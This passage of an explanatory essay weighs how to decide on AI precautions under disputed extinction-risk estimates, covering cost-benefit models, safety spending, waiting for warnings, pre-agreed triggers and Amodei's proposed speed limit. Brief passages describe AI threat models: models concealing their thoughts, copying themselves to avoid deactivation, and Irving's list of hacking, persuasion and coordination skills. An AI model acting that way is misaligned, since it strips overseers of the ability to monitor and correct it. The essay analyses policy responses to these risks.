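Someone who puts the risk at 20% and has a γ of 2 should therefore refuse an AI that only makes people rich but accept one that also doubles their life expectancy. Two people could agree that the risk is 20% and still disagree about whether to build AI, because they disagree about how much it would extend people's lives. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is low enough for them to accept the gamble in every cell of the table.

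The gamble is a choice between this AI now and no such AI ever, so accepting it looks better than it would if people could wait. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause for safety work to his model and allows for growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody is left to carry on, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

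*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, addresses the same question and arrives at a much stricter limit. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that γ is 1.5. Under these assumptions, people should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The sceptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, should therefore build it, and the concerned should not. If γ is 1, the limit rises to 45% and both groups should build it. If γ is 2, the limit falls to about one in 87,000 and neither group should.

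A low limit like 0.28% depends heavily on how much Growiec and Prettner assume life is worth. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With a γ of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's spending, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. The concerned group's 20% still exceeds that limit, but someone who puts the risk at 5% or 10% would now build the AI.

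### How much should we spend on safety?

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones builds his later paper on this calculation and gives no weight to future generations.

His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction about ten years from now. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3% of GDP. Valuing one future generation as well raises the share in the main example to 29.5%.

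Jones also finds cases where the right amount to spend is nothing. In the main example, which supports enormous spending at a 1% risk, the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of safety. This return falls in proportion to the risk, so below a risk of about 0.3% even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth. The median sceptic's 0.12% is under that limit, so the model supports no spending at that figure. That estimate covers the whole period to 2100, and the risk for a single decade is lower still. The concerned group's 20% comes to nearly 3% a decade if it is spread evenly, which is well above the limit.

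Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. But he drew the risk evenly from between 0% and 2%, so only 6% of the runs used a risk as low as the sceptics' 0.12%. The average is therefore a guide for someone who already thinks the sceptics are probably wrong.

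Jones compares his results with Covid, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People could also see Covid killing their neighbours, so the comparison shows what they will pay to avoid a danger they already believe in.

Growiec and Prettner report even larger figures. With a γ of 1, they calculate that it would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is the most that people should give up for a guarantee of avoiding the risk, though, and no such guarantee is available. Jones's figures are lower mainly because, in his model, spending removes only part of the risk and has diminishing returns.

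Growiec and Prettner also argue that even Yann LeCun's low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption. But they calculate this from a total risk of about 2%, which is what they think his view implies *if* AI takes over. Since they also think his view makes a takeover very unlikely, they put his overall risk at 0.01%, 200 times lower. Their calculation doesn't show that someone who believes the risk is 0.01% should give up anything close to 10%.

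The case for spending more than the world does now is much stronger than the case for any of these exact amounts. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since, but 1% of American GDP is over $310 billion a year. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could think Jones's answer was a hundred times too high and still want to spend far more than $50 million. The model's results also depend on an assumption about what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and therefore on whether researchers could use hundreds of billions well.

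### Can high stakes replace evidence?

The formula for the threshold is troubling because a large enough loss lowers the threshold below any credence, and then the quality of the evidence for the danger no longer matters.

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises to use magic to give the mathematician Blaise Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise. The offer is therefore worth a thousand happy days on average, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Philosophers call a way of making decisions *fanatical* if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough benefit over a modest benefit that is certain.

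Some arguments about extinction do look like this. Bostrom has estimated that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. A precaution that caused a million deaths and removed a tenth of the AI risk would be justified if that risk were above one in a billion, a threshold that almost any doubt about AI's safety would meet.

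Thorstad thinks this calculation hides an assumption that extinction risk will be very low in future centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century. Many people who cite the large number of future lives also think the present risk is 15–20% per century. Unless the risk falls far below that level, surviving this century would leave only a small chance that most of those future people will ever live.

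The main reply to the charge of fanaticism is that the disputed probabilities aren't tiny. Even the sceptics' figure of 0.12% is slightly higher than the chance of ten heads in a row, and people routinely buy insurance and fit smoke alarms against smaller risks. The reply is weaker for people whose credence is tiny, such as Vasco Grilo, who put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. If someone like Grilo supported a costly pause only because the future might contain 10^16 people, the charge would apply in full.

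The chance that the precaution prevents a catastrophe, *p* × *f*, also matters. For a treaty that removes a tenth of the risk, this chance is 2% for the concerned and about one in 8,300 for the sceptics. For a donation that removes a ten-millionth of the risk, it is one in 50 million even for the concerned. The charge of fanaticism is therefore more plausible against some personal decisions than against government policy. Even against those decisions it may be too strong, since one vote in a national election also has a tiny chance of changing the result, and few people think voting is fanatical.

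A better defence leaves the distant future out of the calculation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They object that arguments from the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government can't demand. Jones's results support them, since he can justify spending using only the value that people place on their own lives. But his results also show that the probability matters again when the future is left out, because spending is worthwhile at 1% but not at 0.1%.

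A large potential loss is a reason to take a small risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the risk exists. It may justify a precaution when the probability of catastrophe is 1% that would be absurd at one in a trillion, but it gives someone who believes the lower figure no reason to raise their estimate to 1%.

### What if something else would kill us anyway?

Thorstad argues that preventing one catastrophe can matter less when humanity faces many other serious dangers, because the more likely we are to die from something else, the less future there is to save. People often cite those other dangers to argue that preventing it matters more.

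He starts with a simple model in which every century of human life is equally valuable and the risk of extinction never changes. If that risk is *r* per century, the number of centuries we can expect to survive is

(1 − *r*) / *r*

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% in every century, humanity will survive another 999 centuries on average, but if the risk is 20%, the average is only 4. Suppose these figures cover every danger except AI, and AI adds a one-time risk this century. Cutting that AI risk by one percentage point would then add about ten centuries to humanity's expected survival if the other risks total 0.1% per century, and about four years if they total 20%.

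Thorstad finds the same effect in a study of a $250 billion programme to cut the risk from biological weapons and pandemics by 1%. In the study's most favourable model, the programme would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. When he adds a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. He estimates that the best health charities save a year of life for about $100.

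The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has become powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid it. If it survives the next few centuries, the risk will fall and stay low. The research group Rethink Priorities has examined this argument for prioritising extinction risk.

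The table applies Thorstad's formulas to a precaution that removes a tenth of the AI risk and whose downsides are as bad as losing one year of human life.

| Risk from everything except AI | Centuries an AI extinction would cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% per century | 999 | 0.01% |
| 20% per century | 4 | 2.5% |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 0.016% |
| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 15.5 | 0.65% |

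Both groups should take the precaution against AI if other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, are small or will soon pass. If those dangers stay high for 20 centuries or more, only the concerned should take it. A sceptic about AI risk therefore has more reason to guard against AI if they also think the other dangers are unlikely to kill us.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall fast enough. New technology created most of today's danger, and people will keep inventing more technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but much less from weapons they brought with them. Governments could spend more on safety as they grow richer, but each would prefer that others pay. He is right that a permanent fall of several hundredfold needs an explanation, and the hope that people will become wiser is a weak one. But even a modest chance of such a fall matters a lot.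 If there is a one-in-ten chance that the danger passes after two centuries and otherwise it never does, an AI extinction would mean losing about 68 centuries on average, and the threshold would be about 0.15%, only slightly above the sceptics' credence.

His argument addresses claims that preventing extinction has astronomical value, so it does little to weaken a case like Jones's, which counts only people now alive. They would lose the rest of their lives in an AI catastrophe whatever happened to humanity in later centuries. He also sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the other risks. If that worked, surviving the arrival of AI would be worth far more than four centuries, but many people would consider that concentration of power a catastrophe in itself.

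## Should one wait for better evidence before acting?

People who disagree about a precaution can put off the decision until they know more. Waiting is worthwhile if evidence that could change what they do will arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within a few years. The catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution costing 60 units would prevent it. The government can take the precaution now, or wait and take it only if a warning appears. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

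| | A warning would come before the harm | The harm would come first |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 |

If the government can count on a reliable warning, waiting saves it 54 units compared with acting immediately, because nine times out of ten it never has to pay for the precaution. Without a reliable warning, waiting is the same as doing nothing and costs 40 units more than acting immediately.

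Most real cases lie in between. If *w* is the chance that a real danger gives a timely warning, waiting costs

0.1 × (*w* × 60 + (1 − *w*) × 1,000) = 100 − 94*w*

This is below 60 when *w* is above about 43%. False alarms raise that threshold to 54% if a warning would also appear in a fifth of the cases where AI is safe. More worried people need better warnings to justify waiting. At a credence of 20%, and with no false alarms, *w* has to be above 74%. Someone whose credence is below 6% shouldn't take this precaution now, however poor the warnings are.

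Evidence that can't change the decision isn't worth waiting for. The adversarial collaboration's best shared crux was whether testers would find that AI can copy itself and avoid deactivation. Either answer would leave the sceptic Blake's estimate of the risk at about 0.2% and Yael's at 19% or more. If the threshold for acting is 6%, neither has reason to wait for the result. An onlooker at 5% does, because a positive finding would raise their estimate to about 7% if they interpreted it as Yael does.

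### Irving's case for pausing now

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wants a pause now because he expects several basic debates about AI to stay open until it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and uses it to convey that these debates remain open. He thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

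In the example above, someone at 50% should wait only if *w* is above 94%. Irving gives a reason to expect *w* to be much lower. He lists four skills an AI would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning with other AI agents. He says companies already train for abilities close to these, and that the newest models increasingly conceal their thoughts. An AI that is good at concealment would give people less warning of the other three skills.

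His 50% is harder to defend than his point about timing. Open debates don't by themselves put the risk near one half. Suppose there are three independent questions, each with a 50% chance of turning out badly. If everyone dies only when all three turn out badly, the risk is 12.5%. If one bad answer is enough, it is 87.5%. Evidence from a debate can also be useful before the debate is settled. Someone who puts the risk at 3% would pass the 6% threshold after seeing evidence only about twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe.

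A warning also doesn't help people who can no longer act on it. Paul Christiano argues in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the companies couldn't slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

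Pausing is also a form of waiting, since people can resume building AI later but may never regain control of it if they lose it. This favours Irving, though less strongly than it first seems, because delay can also do permanent harm. Patients that AI might have helped save may die in the meantime, and a country that falls behind a hostile rival may not catch up.

### Policies that help either way

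Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and advise governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their proposals include better cyber defences, transparency from developers, whistleblower protection, and rules requiring companies to report incidents. They think most of these would help whatever AI turns out to be.

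The threshold formula shows why such policies can appeal to both sides. If a measure costs *C* but also brings an ordinary benefit *B* that has nothing to do with catastrophe, it pays when

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*f* × *L*)

A cyber defence programme that costs 5 units and prevents 7 units of everyday fraud has a threshold below zero, so even someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at zero should support it.

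Transparency and incident reports can also make waiting safer. Suppose the government in the first example has a 30% chance of a timely warning. Waiting costs about 72 units and acting now costs 60, so it should act now. If better monitoring raises the chance of a timely warning to 50%, waiting costs 53. The government should therefore pay up to 7 units for the monitoring, even if it has no other use.

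Some AI companies have accepted policies of this sort. Anthropic has proposed that developers report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require some of the transparency the company wants. In June 2026 another plan from a leading developer called for a national resilience strategy covering computing power, biological defence and cybersecurity, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

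These policies may, however, remove very little of the risk. At a credence of 20%, the expected loss in the example is 200 units, and a measure that removes 1% of the risk leaves 198. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expressed a similar view in June 2026, writing that safety advocates had concentrated on transparency and on keeping options open, and that "these are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

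Some resilience policies also help only if one side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly released models, so that defenders have good tools and society doesn't depend on a few companies. They acknowledge that this approach could make a superintelligence harder to control. If the concerned are right, the approach would be a serious mistake, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.

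### Choosing without an agreed probability

The hard choices are the ones that cost a lot if AI is safe. Suppose a government can carry on as before, require safety tests that cost 1 unit and remove 10% of the loss, or impose a long pause that costs 60 units and removes 80%. The first two columns of figures show each option's total cost, and the next two show its expected cost at the two pooled credences from the adversarial collaboration.

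| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe | Expected cost at 10.06% | Expected cost at 1.7% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 | 100.6 | 17.0 | 740 |
| Require tests | 901 | 1 | 91.5 | 16.3 | 641 |
| Long pause | 260 | 60 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 60 |

**Expected value.** Someone who minimises expected loss should choose the pause if they pool the two groups' probabilities with the arithmetic mean, and the tests if they use the geometric mean of the odds. If they use the sceptics' own estimate of 0.12%, they should carry on. The standard objection is that this method needs a probability, which is what people disagree about. Pooling provides one, but the decision then depends on which average they use, and few voters would accept that as a way to settle whether to pause AI.

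The **minimax regret** rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. *Regret* is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss from the best option, given how things turned out. If AI is dangerous, carrying on leads to a loss of 1,000 and the pause to a loss of 260, so carrying on has a regret of 740. If AI is safe, the pause leads to a loss of 60 and carrying on to none, so the pause has a regret of 60. The rule therefore picks the pause.

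They would pick the pause even if everybody agreed that the chance of danger was one in a trillion, because the rule doesn't use probabilities. Their choice can also change when somebody adds an option they would reject. Imagine a crash programme to build AI as fast as possible, which would gain 1,000 units if AI is safe and lose 5,000 if it is dangerous. Its greatest regret is 4,740, so they would never choose it. But adding it increases the regret of the other options if AI is safe, and their greatest regrets become 1,000 for carrying on, 1,001 for the tests and 1,060 for the pause. They would now choose to carry on instead of pausing.

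A milder version of minimax regret uses each side's credence to calculate its expected regret for each option. At a credence of 20%, the pause is best, and the expected loss from the tests is 81 units higher. At 0.12%, carrying on is best, and the expected loss from the pause is 59 units higher. The pause still has the smallest maximum regret, but only just. If the loss from pausing were 100 units instead of 60, the tests would be best under this version, while the pause would still be best under ordinary minimax regret. The milder version seems the better rule for a dispute like this one, though somebody has to decide whose credences to include, since one person at 99.99% can change the result.

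The *precautionary principle* has many versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this weak version, a minister can't reject the tests merely because nobody has proved the danger. But nobody can judge whether the pause is cost-effective without some idea of how probable the danger is.

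A strong version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe, which leaves only the pause. A more formal version, *maximin*, selects the option with the least bad worst case. The worst-case losses are 1,000, 901 and 260, so maximin also selects the pause.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that there are risks on every side, so the strong precautionary principle can forbid both acting and not acting. Suppose a pause might let a hostile government build powerful AI first, causing a loss of 1,200 units. Nobody can show that pausing, carrying on or relying on tests is safe, so the principle rules out all three. Maximin still gives an answer, but it switches to the tests, however unlikely that outcome is. People who couldn't agree on the probability of a disaster would then argue about which disasters to include in the table.

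### Agreeing beforehand what evidence will count

A government can also decide now what it will do if certain evidence appears, such as pausing AI development. Sceptics can expect to lose little by agreeing to such a commitment, since they think the evidence will probably never appear, and people who are concerned get a pause in the cases where it matters most.

The choice of threshold is a choice between two kinds of error. Take the precaution from the first example, which costs 60 units and prevents the whole loss. A sensitive trigger would go off in time in 90% of the cases where AI is dangerous, and by mistake in 40% of the cases where it is safe. A cautious trigger would go off in 50% and 5%. At a credence of 10%, the sensitive trigger costs

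0.1 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 1,000) + 0.9 × 0.4 × 60 = 37

| | Credence 10% | Credence 1% | Credence 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Sensitive trigger | 37 | 25 | 24 |
| Cautious trigger | 56 | 8.3 | 3.6 |
| Never act | 100 | 10 | 1.2 |

The person at 10% prefers the sensitive trigger and the person at 1% prefers the cautious one, so their disagreement about the odds leads them to disagree about the threshold too. But both would rather have the cautious trigger than act now or never act, so they could reasonably settle on it. The sceptic at 0.12% still does better by refusing it.

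People also need a measure on which to base limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much more capable.

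Someone also has to take the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Outside evaluators working inside the company would check them. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how little the public might learn. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so if a costly pause depended on it, each side could choose the interpretation it preferred. Companies might also look for the most lenient evaluator, so Anthropic's proposed framework would have someone else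 rate evaluators and assign them.

Even a perfect measurement is little help if it comes too late. If progress doubles in speed, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic, a safety margin meant to last a year runs out in six months. Rules can protect against this by requiring developers to stop at each threshold until they have shown that their safeguards work. Late evidence then only prolongs the delay, whereas it can mean a catastrophe if developers may continue until someone detects danger. Sceptics will object that the delay could last for ever, because no company can prove that a new system is harmless.

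### Amodei's speed limit

On 30 November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies called for limits within hours of each other. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for rules that would make companies prove their safeguards work before crossing the next threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on the speed of development. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

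His speed limit targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic will start with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

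The waiting period is mostly a fixed delay. A new model triggers it, but bad test results wouldn't lengthen it unless the agency intervened. The January date depends more on evidence, though Anthropic judges its own progress. Even so, a fixed delay gives people time to notice a warning, and Anthropic says it used the extra weeks to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day wait is almost nothing. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days per generation would add up to between a year and a year and a half. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise calls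 the standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". In judging the 14 days, the total matters less than what people could learn in each interval, and two weeks is a short time to test a model that may be hiding something.

Other critics distrust the person proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed in September that an unregulated race would lead to the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks would rather make companies pay for the damage their products do than have officials approve the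 products.

Relying on liability means waiting for evidence, because courts award damages after someone has been hurt. It works well for harms that people survive and companies can afford. But no court can award damages after an extinction, and once damages would exceed a company's whole value, liability gives it no extra reason to avoid greater harm. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability as well as regulation, which seems right if the worst outcomes are at all likely.

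### Agreeing on what to do

People can sometimes agree on what to do without settling the odds. In their November debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo both wanted society to prepare for an intelligence explosion, though one put the chance of it before 2029 at about 20% and the other above 50%. They agreed on much more than Patel had expected, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a global treaty on superintelligence.

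Their agreement isn't surprising, because the burden of a plan is small compared with the harm it might prevent, so its threshold is probably far below 20%. They would be more likely to disagree about more demanding measures. Suppose one person gives an explosion a 20% chance and thinks it would end in catastrophe 5% of the time, while another says 50% for both. (The second person's figures are invented, though Erdil and Kokotajlo did disagree about how well future AI would treat people.) The first person's estimate of the overall risk is 1% and the second's is 25%. Both can support a plan with a threshold of 0.1%, but only the second should support a pause with a threshold of 5%.

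They may also disagree about when to act. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and if he is right, a pause that starts in 2030 would be too late. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave time to collect more evidence and win over the public. In the episode's subtitle, Patel warns that if companies pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake." A government that can get the public to accept only one long pause has to decide which forecast to plan for.
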